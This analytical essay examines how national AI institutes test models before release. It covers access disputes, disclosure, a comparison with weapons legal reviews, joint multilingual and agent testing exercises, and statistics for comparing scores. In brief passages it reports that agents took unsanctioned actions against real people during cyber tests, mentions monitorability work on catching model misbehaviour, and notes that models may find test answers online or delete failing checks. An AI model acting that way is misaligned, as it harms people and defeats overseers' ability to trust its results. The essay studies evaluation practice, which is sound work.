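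The administration reversed course on 11 October and restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, The Telegraph reported. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Neither the White House nor the two companies it had asked immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times. The change allowed developers to share models with AISI but did not require them to, and the White House could make the same request again.

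### Who tested the November models

In September, The Next Web had suggested that the next launches would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Two came in November.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its system card contains a section on misaligned behavior that AISI found, so AISI almost certainly had the model before release. AISI published its own cyber report on 1 December, but the abstract does not give the dates when it had access.

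SecureBio's dates are more informative. It received the model on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November it received updated versions that were candidates for launch, and it delivered its final report on 13 November. It therefore had 18 days of testing, but only seven with the launch candidates. An institute that reports "nearly three weeks of access" may likewise have had only one week with anything close to the model the public received.

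Anthropic's launch on 9 November reveals less about government access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are again one underlying model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the system card includes a report by METR. METR is a private organization, so its report doesn't show whether AISI's access to Anthropic's models had resumed in practice.

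The American government has the widest formal access to American models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are still in force in updated form. Without published reports, it is hard to tell how long CAISI spends on each model. Institutes could easily disclose the date they received each version without revealing anything about their tests.

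### What institutes publish

AISI publishes the most. Its December report covers a test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra breached the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

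AISI is also fairly open about its own mishaps. When agents acted against real people during its cyber tests in July, it disclosed that it had found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts with seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Because AISI included the number of attempts, readers can work out that about 8% of them went wrong.

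Other findings appear in developers' own documents. The GPT-6 Astra card includes about two pages on AISI's alignment work and about one on its monitorability work, which concerns how easily an overseer can catch a model's misbehavior, for instance by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's own chapter on monitorability is nearly 30 pages long. Publishing in the card lets readers see the institute's results alongside the company's, usually on release day. But the company controls the document, and readers can't see findings that the card omits unless the institute publishes them separately.

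The least open reviews, now including CAISI's, produce no public findings at all.

Governments without early access can still examine what developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how transparent and verifiable they are. Such a comparison can show that a company has stopped reporting a test, but not what the result would have been.

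### The Canadian case for openness

In February 2026, after talks between the Network's members and the industry, the AI Security Institute listed what evaluators should share among the open questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the government department ISED, took up the question in July. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as open as possible by default, because nobody can trust, compare or act on a result without knowing how the evaluator obtained it.

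The paper asks every evaluator to disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. For example, if a second AI model grades the answers, the report should name its version, give its instructions and explain how far humans checked its grades. An automated grader that misclassifies polite evasions as refusals will bias every score in the same direction, and only a human check is likely to reveal the error.

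The paper also recommends withholding question sets about weapons or cyberattacks, which can contain instructions, and full accounts of how testers defeated a model's safeguards. Publishing either could help someone carry out an attack. Instead, the paper recommends publishing how the evaluator built and checked the test, a general description of its contents and perhaps some invented examples.

Contamination is a reason to withhold even harmless test questions. Once a test is public, developers may train later models on it, deliberately or not, and those models then score well from memory. Some evaluators put a unique marker in published test data so that they can detect this later, but that doesn't prevent it. Withholding only a few questions doesn't help much, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many similar ones for training. The Canadian institute concludes that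 evaluators must withhold a large share of the test, and suggests that government institutes are well placed to keep it. Evaluators can also use the withheld questions as a control. If a model does much better on the published questions than on equally hard secret ones, it has probably seen the published ones.

The paper distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, including the members of the Network, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to repair it. An institute can therefore refuse to publish a method of defeating safeguards and still send it to another institute. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, had similarly argued that it was in the UK and US institutes' own interest to share some categories of information with the Network,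 withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

This is a good guide for results that an institute is free to release, but it leaves out two important reasons for secrecy. The first is that a developer that hands over an unreleased model exposes trade secrets, such as how its safeguards work and what its next product can do. The institute may not be free to disclose these, as with manufacturers' data in weapons reviews. The second is that some information is classified, such as the American order's cyber threshold, and a guide to good reporting can't make it public.

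### What institutes can share without their tasks

Institutes that keep their tests secret can still make their reviews consistent, because much of the useful information is not in the test tasks themselves.

| What an institute shares | What another institute can learn | What it still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Method, including access, tools and limits on effort | Whether the two tests were similar enough to compare | Whether the tasks were well designed |
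| Error margins | Whether a gap between scores could be chance | Faults in the tasks or the grading |
| Grades for the new model and an older one | How far the new model has advanced | Which skills account for the advance |
| The fact that a model crossed a threshold | That the other government sees a reason to act | Whether the two thresholds are equally strict |

A difference in testing methods is often enough to explain why two institutes disagree. If one tested the public product and the other tested a version without safeguards, they should expect different results, and they can understand why without seeing each other's test questions.

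Error margins prevent false alarms. In the Canadian paper's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its likely range on similar questions is 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better. Margins are wider when a test has few runs. In April, AISI found that an early version of Mythos completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%.

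By the same calculation, 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are consistent with a true success rate of 74% or more, and 11 in 11 with 72% or more. The test therefore can't show which of the two Astra models is better at breaking into that network. These margins cover only repeated runs on the same network, so they don't indicate how either model would do on a different one.

Grades become more useful when each institute also tests an older model that everyone can get. Suppose one institute's secret test gives the old model 20% and the new one 60%, while another's gives them 45% and 80%. Both institutes have found a large advance, even though their scores for the new model differ by 20 points. If the second institute had found a rise from 45% to only 47%, the institutes would have a real disagreement to investigate. AISI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy provides such a reference point.

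A body can also announce that a model has crossed a threshold without publishing the test. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had both reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that only Astra had reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement. A government could make the same kind of announcement, but another government would learn little from it without knowing how strict the threshold is. Publishing grades alongside the verdicts would gradually reveal a secret threshold. If a model with 58% fell below it and one with 61% crossed it, anyone could work out that the threshold was between those two grades.

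Classified thresholds are therefore the hardest to compare publicly, but allies could still compare them with each other. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have exchanged intelligence under a formal agreement since 1946, and a cyber threshold is not obviously more sensitive than what they already share. AISI would also need access to the model itself. Even with clearance to see the American threshold in September, British officials could have had no version of Mythos 5.1 to test against it.

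## Whether weapons reviews are good evidence about AI reviews

Governments have tested AI models before release for only about three years, which is too short to show whether their reviews will become more alike. They have reviewed weapons for much longer. Sweden and the US both began in 1974, and the parties to Additional Protocol I have worked under a common rule for almost half a century. If the two kinds of review are alike in the ways that matter, the history of weapons reviews is evidence about the future of AI reviews.

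The argument has four premises:

1. Each state reviews new weapons on its own, before it uses them, and nobody outside the state checks the result.
2. These reviews have diverged in rigor, criteria and openness.
3. They have diverged because Article 36 specifies no procedure, states keep their reviews secret, some states have far more expertise than others, and no outside body checks the work.
4. National reviews of AI models share these causes.

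AI reviews will therefore diverge too, unless something counters the causes. The claim about causes is the weakest part of the argument, but the other parts also need some qualification.

### The missing outside check

For the most part, nobody outside a state checks its weapons reviews. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) note in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that military AI has no agreed verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. National reviews are therefore the main way for a state to show that it can use its military AI lawfully. Dienelt adds that Article 36 imposes an obligation of conduct, not of result, so a state must make a determination, but the article does not prescribe which one.

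Dienelt describes a proposal from the 1970s for a committee of 31 states, elected for three-year terms, that would have recommended bans or restrictions on particular weapons by majority vote. Other delegations wanted an independent institution to collect facts about weapons. Opponents objected that these ideas implied disarmament, which was outside the scope of the talks. Either body would have given reviewers in different countries shared recommendations or facts to compare their own conclusions with, though neither would have audited national reviews.

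### Different procedures, and possibly different verdicts

The evidence that weapons reviews differ comes mainly from the nine states that answered SIPRI's questionnaire, which are not a representative sample. Their answers may also exaggerate some differences. For example, a ministry that does not mention a military doctor may still consult one. A single round of answers also cannot show that procedures have become less alike over time. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Switzerland did not review weapons systematically before 2007, and Germany used a different format until 2015. The evidence supports the claim that reviews differ, but "diverged" wrongly implies that they started out alike.

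There is much less evidence about verdicts, because the survey covers only procedures. But some of the rules would lead to different verdicts on some weapons. Dienelt points out that the wording of Article 36 allows a state to approve a weapon that has only one lawful use. Germany asks for enough scenarios in which using the weapon would be lawful, militarily meaningful and operationally possible. Suppose a bomb spreads its fragments so widely that forces could lawfully drop it only on warships far out at sea. A state applying only the Article 36 minimum could approve the bomb for that use, while Germany might well reject it.

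Reviewers can disagree even when they use the same criteria. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that defends a government's computer networks. The system has had a public review in the style of Article 36, may not disrupt or destroy anything outside the government's own networks, and has a kill switch. The paper scores it above the threshold for human control for mixed military and civilian targets, though not for wholly civilian ones. Three independent raters all scored it below the threshold, and the paper calls its own favorable result its weakest claim. Because the system is hypothetical and no decision depended on the ratings, this only suggests how governments' reviews might differ.

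### Causes that nobody has isolated

Specialists have suggested several reasons for the differences. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point to the "absence of standard review methods and protocols". Buchan writes that secrecy can lead to "inconsistency in the intensity of legal reviews", and that leaving key terms undefined has led to disagreement about what Article 36 requires. His source on secrecy is a summary of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, not a comparison between open and secret reviews.

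It is still plausible that weapons reviews are less consistent when countries cannot see each other's decisions. The ICRC advises each reviewing authority to keep an archive, because consulting its past decisions helps it decide consistently. Reviewers in other countries usually cannot consult that archive, so they cannot tell when they are treating a similar weapon more leniently.

To isolate the causes, a researcher would need reviews that differ in only one respect, and weapons reviews do not provide them. Article 36 lets every party choose its own procedure, and no outside body checks any state's reviews. Because these conditions are the same everywhere, they can explain why nothing prevented Belgian and Dutch reviews from differing, but not why they differ. Secrecy and expertise vary from state to state, but so do treaty obligations, budgets and purchasing systems.

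Some of these other factors may matter more. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lieber Institute, 2024) reviews a decade of written submissions to the talks on autonomous weapons. It finds "clear divergences in practice", most of which concern what states do and which legal obligations they have adopted. If obligations explain much of the variation, a detailed common procedure would not remove that part. Jevglevskaja regards the flexibility of Article 36 as useful because each state can adopt the process that best suits its own organization, so on this view states' reviews differ partly by choice.

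The claim that secrecy causes inconsistency is a reasonable guess until someone tests it, and the Netherlands offers the best chance to do so. It did not publish its review opinions until 2019. In 2020, its review commission advised the minister to release almost all the earlier ones, with some passages removed, and to publish new ones whenever possible. The commission's secretary, J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, describes the change in the Lieber Institute's *Transparency and the Experience of the Netherlands* (2024) and concludes that the benefits far outweigh any concerns. His role means he is not a neutral judge, but the opinions are on a government website. A researcher could compare Dutch opinions from before and after the change, or compare them with those of another state that bought the same weapon.

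### How far AI reviews share the causes

AI reviews share all four supposed causes to some extent. The institutes have no common text on how to test a model, and no outside body checks their work. The American cyber threshold is classified. The institutes also have unequal expertise and money. In *Check Before Launch*, the American think tank Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. That is 50% more than the Associated Press figure, but Third Way still considers it too small.

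AI reviewers, however, are less secretive and isolated than weapons reviewers were. AISI publishes detailed results and has tested models jointly with its American counterpart. Work on common methods also began much sooner. The ICRC published its guide to weapons reviews 29 years after states adopted Additional Protocol I, and SIPRI's compendium followed 11 years later. The Network was publishing guidance on evaluations within about three years of AISI's founding. The weapons record therefore shows what happens when states do very little to coordinate for decades, which may not be the case with AI.

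### Who else has made the comparison

Few authors, if any, have compared Article 36 reviews directly with government tests of civilian AI models. The nearest comparison is *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, in which Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano use experience with cyber weapons to suggest how states should review military AI. A Hoover Institution article draws lessons for AI weapons from the mixed record of regulating expanding bullets and chemical weapons. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, by Shaw, Herzog and Potter, comes closer to civilian models by arguing that AI laboratories' decisions about releasing advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction, but it draws on arms control rather than national legal review.

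People who write about testing AI before release tend to choose comparisons other than weapons reviews. Third Way likens AI models to cars, medicine and nuclear energy, which the US regulates before they reach the public. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) compares the American agreements with Chinese practice.

A direct comparison is probably lacking because lawyers who study Article 36 write mainly about armed forces, while most people who test AI models come from computer science or security. Without one, the argument has had little expert criticism. Goussac and Liivoja, who know weapons reviews well, warn that the established methods do not transfer straightforwardly even to military AI. They are writing about how to review AI, not about whether national reviews will differ, but their warning is still relevant to anyone who extends the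 comparison to civilian models.

### A state's own weapon and a company's model

A state that reviews a weapon usually wants it for its own forces. A national institute tests a product that a private company owns and will probably sell in many countries, so its motives are different. A defense ministry that has spent years developing a missile has a strong reason to hope it passes, whereas AISI gains nothing directly when an OpenAI model does well. But governments do want their own AI companies to succeed commercially, and the US has more at stake than countries with no leading developer.

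Reviewers' access to test data also differs. An army can refuse to buy a missile until the manufacturer supplies the data, but an AI institute that is not a customer does not have this leverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines governments outside the frontier of AI development. These governments have to deal with abilities that a model acquires in training, often in another country, and that every product built on the model inherits. International bodies have even less power. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, the organization that oversees the ban on chemical weapons cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review.

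Goussac and Liivoja point out that private developers also hold much of the information needed to review military AI, so the contrast with weapons is limited. A ministry that buys a targeting program as a service is in a similar position to AISI.

On balance, private ownership makes AI reviews more likely to diverge. Governments that need the consent of a company and its home government will sometimes test different versions of a model or be unable to test it at all, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

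### A legal question and an empirical one

A weapons reviewer asks whether using a weapon would break the law. Because states have joined different treaties, two reviewers can correctly give opposite answers about the same weapon. An AI institute mostly asks what a model can do, which doesn't depend on the country. This should make disagreement less common in AI reviews, at least about measurements. Verdicts can still differ, because governments may have good reasons to set different thresholds.

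The contrast is only partial, because weapons reviewers also need physical evidence, such as a weapon's failure rate. Goussac and Liivoja argue that reviewers of military AI should identify the conditions under which a system is lawful, instead of simply permitting or prohibiting it. Identifying those conditions requires a good deal of testing.

Facts about an AI model can also be hard to establish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to give their assessments enough statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, to find meaningful effects. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who can complete a laboratory task from 20% to 40%. An institute that compares 50 novices who have the model with 50 who do not has only about a 60% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If two institutes each run this study, almost half the time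 one will report an effect and the other will not, even though they used the same method on the same model. With 200 novices in each group, they would disagree less than 2% of the time.

Because the question is empirical, states lose one legitimate reason to disagree, that they have joined different treaties, but their studies can now give different results by chance. With small human studies, these chance disagreements could easily be more common than the treaty-based ones. Larger studies would at least reduce them, whereas more testing cannot resolve a disagreement that comes from different treaties.

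### A binding duty and voluntary review

Article 36 binds the parties to the Protocol, while most national institutes test models only with the developer's agreement. Yet most parties to the Protocol have no known review procedure, so the binding duty does not appear to have made their practice uniform.

However, a binding rule gives every weapons reviewer the same question to answer, and AI institutes have no equivalent. For example, the NSA's test of hacking ability and China's test of forbidden answers have almost no subject matter in common. Even a shared question has limited effect, since Goussac and Liivoja argue that national reviews do not promote a common understanding of what international law means. Without a shared question, AI reviews have even less to make them consistent.

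Voluntary testing also lets a company stop working with an institute whose findings it dislikes, which gives the institute a reason to be lenient. Third Way proposes making vetting mandatory for the most powerful models and banning the release of any that fail. If the US alone did this, American reviews might improve, but the legal gap between them and British reviews would grow. Most AI reviews are voluntary, which makes divergence somewhat more likely, mainly because participation can vary by country, company and even model.

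### Testing the same model twice

Several institutes can test exact copies of one model if they check that they have the same version. They can repeat an automated test many times at modest cost and learn how much their results differ.

Weapons reviewers have this opportunity too, but much less of it. Allies often buy the same missile, and Boddens Hosang suggests that states reviewing the same product can compare their work with published results. But a published opinion mostly shows another state's reasoning, and repeating the firing trials behind it would be expensive.

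Measuring a disagreement does not resolve it, because the institutes still have to exchange their results and find out why they differ. The British and American tests of o1 and Kimi K3 were joint projects, so they cannot show how far apart two independent reviews would have been. Even so, repeat testing makes lasting divergence in AI reviews less likely. Weapons reviewers can disagree for decades without knowing it, but two institutes with conflicting scores for the same model have a specific problem to investigate.

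### How much the analogy supports

The history of weapons reviews suggests that if national AI institutes continue to work without agreed procedures or regular comparison of their results, their procedures will probably remain different for a long time. Weapons reviewers' procedures remained different despite a common treaty rule and voluntary guidance, and most AI institutes do not even have a common rule.

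Weapons reviews cannot be used to estimate how often institutes will reach conflicting verdicts on the same AI model, because they include almost no pairs of verdicts on the same weapon. They also cannot establish which cause of disagreement matters most, so they give little guidance on which to address first. Two institutes could produce better evidence within weeks by testing the same version of a model separately and comparing results only after both had finished.

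## Shared tests and common methods

In autumn 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes ran a small version of that experiment for the Network. They each tested the same model on the same questions, got different scores, and compared their code to find out why. The Network has since organized two larger exercises and published common guidance on testing.

### The Network

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), with a mission statement about advancing AI safety. In December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* links the new name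 to a tighter focus on the science of testing. The UK is coordinating the Network in 2026.

The members agree more easily on methods than on their purpose. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members may have different aims, but this need not stop the technical work. Kenya and the US, for example, can count correct answers in the same way even if they run the test for different reasons.

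### One model, three scores

The 2024 pilot tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three benchmarks, which are fixed public sets of test questions. One of them, GSM8K, consists of grade-school math problems. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The model scored 96.4% in the US test, 94.8% in the UK test and 89.9% in the Singapore test.

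The teams exchanged code and transcripts to find the cause. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to differences in how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write before the software cut it off. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its original error rate had been more than two and a half times the corrected one.

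On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, the scores were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. The teams had chosen different prompts on purpose. The UK and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, while the US team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. To reconcile these scores, the institutes would have to agree on how much effort testers should put into prompting, since there were no mistakes to fix.

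The US also ran a test of general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. However, the American team wrote the worked examples in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap.

### What translation and grading did to the results

In the Network's second exercise, in February 2025, members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests, and speakers of each language at the member institutes graded the answers. On average, they found 85% of one model's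 answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Both models are now far behind the best, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the errors the exercise exposed could still occur.

Some of the difference between the English and Malay scores arose because translation had changed the questions. One English prompt asked the model to translate the word "Hello" into Spanish. In the Malay version, "Hello" had become "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" isn't an English word. Another prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a verb that means "copy", which sounds innocent.

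Grading caused larger errors. A separate AI model graded every answer first, and Vij and colleagues compared its grades with the human ones. The two sets of grades differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the AI grader accepted it because of the warning.

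The Japanese team published a fuller breakdown for one set of 400 answers from each model. For one model, people judged 81 answers unacceptable. The AI grader flagged 41 of them and never rejected an answer that people had accepted. An institute that relied on the grader alone would have reported 10% of answers as unacceptable instead of 20%. For the other model, it would have reported under 3% instead of 7.5%. If every institute had used this grader, their results would have been consistent but too favorable. They would also have overstated the ratio between the two models' rates of unacceptable answers, because the grader missed a larger share of the second model's.

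Human graders also disagreed with each other. Testers asked two models how a rogue agent could disable copyright enforcement, and one model gave similar answers in English and French. The English grader thought the answer was too vague to act on, but the French grader thought it was detailed enough. The Japanese graders could see the AI grader's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. In its next exercise, the Network moved those verdicts off the main grading sheet.

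A smaller part of the exercise tested hacking skills. The members agreed on all the prompts and settings beforehand, and the UK ran the tests. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved much of the time that the pilot teams had spent reconciling their results.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested models working as agents. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the UK led the other, on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

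Agents use software tools, so the translators had to deal with code as well as prompts. Sometimes they translated a name in the task but not in the tool that the agent needed, and the tool failed for reasons unrelated to the agent's safety. Grading was also harder than for simple answers, because the grader had to judge a whole series of actions. One AI grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Some AI graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The two agents' average pass rates were about 46% and 23%, so the grading errors were roughly as large as the 23-point difference that the test was meant to measure.

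In the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and the easier Intercode, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting did. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. (The affected model is labelled E in the full report but F in AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*.) The simulated computers also had faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have understated what the models could do.

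In 2025, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes, but that result has not lasted. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million for a stronger model in 2026, the length of task the model could handle grew sixfold. AISI's advice from the exercise still applies. It said that before a full test, the tester should find the point at which extra tokens stop helping and set the limit beyond it.

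The members learned a lot from the later exercises about what can go wrong with a test, but less about whether institutes working separately would agree. In February 2025, Singapore ran nearly all the language tests, though Japan and Australia repeated them in one language each. In July, the institutes first checked that their setups matched and then divided the settings among themselves. The 2024 pilot remains the clearest comparison of separate results, but it used easy tests and a public model. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Network's meeting in Seoul that July, describes plans for more guidance, especially on agents, but doesn't mention a fourth exercise.

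### The British and American tests of 2024

The British and American institutes also tested two unreleased models together in late 2024, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They exchanged ideas about method but ran what NIST called "separate but complementary tests". The table compares the share of hacking challenges that each new model solved with the score of the best older or rival model that the institute tested.

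| Model tested | US: new model | US: best comparison | UK: new model | UK: best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

In both evaluations, the American and British institutes got opposite results when they compared the new model with its best rival. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the new Claude was slightly behind in the American test and ahead in the British one. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 was ahead in the American test and behind in the British one.

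The American and British results for o1 probably don't seriously disagree. The US used the 40 public Cybench challenges, while the UK used a set of 47, 32 of them private. The table gives the UK's results only at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, which has just 13 tasks according to the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI. With so few British tasks, and standard errors of about 8 points on the American scores, chance could easily explain the gaps. The report also gives o1's British score as 46% in its opening findings but 36% in its detailed results, and if 46% is right, o1 tied with the best of the other models.

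AISI's own score for the upgraded Claude rose by as much, from 36% in November to 46% in December, when Claude was the comparison model for o1. With 13 tasks, 10 points is little more than one task. A change in the agent or the scoring rule could also have caused the rise.

Using different tests covers more capabilities. In the American test, o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model solved, while on the British tasks for finding and exploiting software flaws, it solved none that the comparison models hadn't. But two institutes that share no tasks cannot tell whether their methods give consistent results. If each added a small common set to its own tests, they could compare their methods and keep the wider coverage. The 15 public challenges in the British set would have been an obvious choice.

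### Common software and written guidance

The institutes already share some of their tools. The AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for running tests, as an open-source program, partly to help people in different countries coordinate. Singapore has a similar program called Moonshot. American testers adapted Cybench to run on Inspect, and the 2025 exercise used their version. Using the same software for routine jobs such as querying the model and recording its answers reduces accidental differences between tests. Testers still set the prompts and the token limit themselves, however, and a bug in the shared software would affect everyone who uses it.

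Written guidance followed in early 2026, when NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft is voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. The comment mainly addresses the reliability of AI agents. The Network's members built on the draft for their first guidance document, launched in Seoul in July 2026.

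The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. It advises them to decide why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure, then check that the benchmark measures it. The SQuAD2.0 scores show why the document fixes the scoring but lets testers adapt prompts to each model. Using the UK's basic prompt for every model would measure how well each model copes with that prompt, so testers who want to measure reading ability need an approach closer to the American one.

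The Network recommends splitting tasks into three groups to keep those used for tuning prompts separate from those used for scoring. A tester uses two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves, then 70% to 80% of the rest to refine the prompts. The remaining 20% to 30% provide the final score, and the tester doesn't look at them until then. The tester should also record every setting tried and why it was dropped. This is the closest the Network has come to a common standard of effort, though it doesn't specify how long testers should search for a good prompt.

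The split also requires a lot of tasks. Cybench has 40 challenges, so only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score. For a model that solves about half, that score would have a standard error of 14 to 18 percentage points. The Network calls the percentages in the split a rule of thumb, and with a small benchmark it would make sense to tune the prompts on a different set of tasks.

Other advice concerns mistakes that are hard to notice. When two companies host the same open-weight model, one may run a compressed version that performs worse. A model may also find the test answers online, or delete a check that it is failing. Testers should therefore record which company hosted the model and which version of the test they ran, keep complete transcripts, and read some of them.

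The Network's document leaves out tests of agents and tests of safeguards. These tests make up much of a national institute's work before a model's release, and people and AI graders agreed least on the agent results. NIST's draft covers agents in more depth, but the Network has not yet agreed on its own guidance. The document also leaves out how to interpret results, so it can make measurements more consistent but not the verdicts based on them.

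### How large a gap means something

Even if institutes agreed completely on method, some differences in their results would remain due to chance. For example, two institutes could get different scores for the same model if each drew 200 tasks at random from one large pool, of which the model can solve about half, and let it try each task once.

The standard error of each score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. Errors in two separate scores combine, so their difference has a standard error of about 3.5 × √2, or 5 points. A 5-point gap would therefore be unremarkable, but if one institute gets 44% and the other 56%, the 12-point gap is 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 60 comparisons, so the institutes should suspect a difference in procedure.

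If both institutes use the same 200 tasks, neither can get an easier set, and their scores can differ by chance only because the model's performance varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose the model always solves 80 of the tasks, never solves another 80, and solves the remaining 40 half the time. Only those 40 can make the scores differ by chance, and the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 percentage points.

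| Tasks | Attempts at each task | Standard error of the difference | A 12-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1 | 5.0 points | 2.4 |
| Different | 10 | 4.5 points | 2.7 |
| Same | 1 | 2.2 points | 5.4 |
| Same | 10 | 0.7 points | 17 |

Repeating each task ten times barely helps when the institutes use different tasks, but it helps a lot when they use the same ones. The benefit depends on how much the model's results vary between attempts. In the 2025 exercise, one model had mixed results across attempts on 49% of the Intercode tasks and the other on 57%, so real models can be much less predictable than the one in the example.

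The American test of o1 shows the effect with real data, although it compares two models rather than two institutes. o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the upgraded Claude solved 14. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But both models attempted the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that Claude did plus four more. Taking this into account cuts the standard error to under 5 points. The evidence is still limited, because two equally good models that differed on four challenges would split them 4–0, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

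The same reasoning suggests that the 2024 pilot did not remove every difference on GSM8K. After debugging, the British score was 94.8% and the American score was 96.4%. The remaining 1.6-point gap was about twice the standard error of the difference, even without allowing for the shared questions.

Using the same tasks makes it easier to detect a difference in procedure, but it doesn't make either score a better estimate of the model's ability. If the 200 tasks happen to be unusually easy, both institutes will overrate the model by the same amount. NIST addresses this in separate guidance on statistics. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance essentially distinguishes how well a model does on a particular benchmark from how well it would do on similar tasks in general, and the two measures need different calculations. Institutes comparing their methods need the first measure, while a government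 deciding whether a model is dangerous needs the second.

### Borrowing the proficiency test

Laboratories that analyze blood or drinking water routinely check each other through proficiency testing. An organizer sends every laboratory an identical sample, such as water containing a certain amount of lead. Each laboratory measures it without seeing the others' results. The organizer then subtracts the accepted value from each result and divides the difference by a standard deviation that reflects how much variation is tolerable to get a score. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and a score beyond 3 means the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

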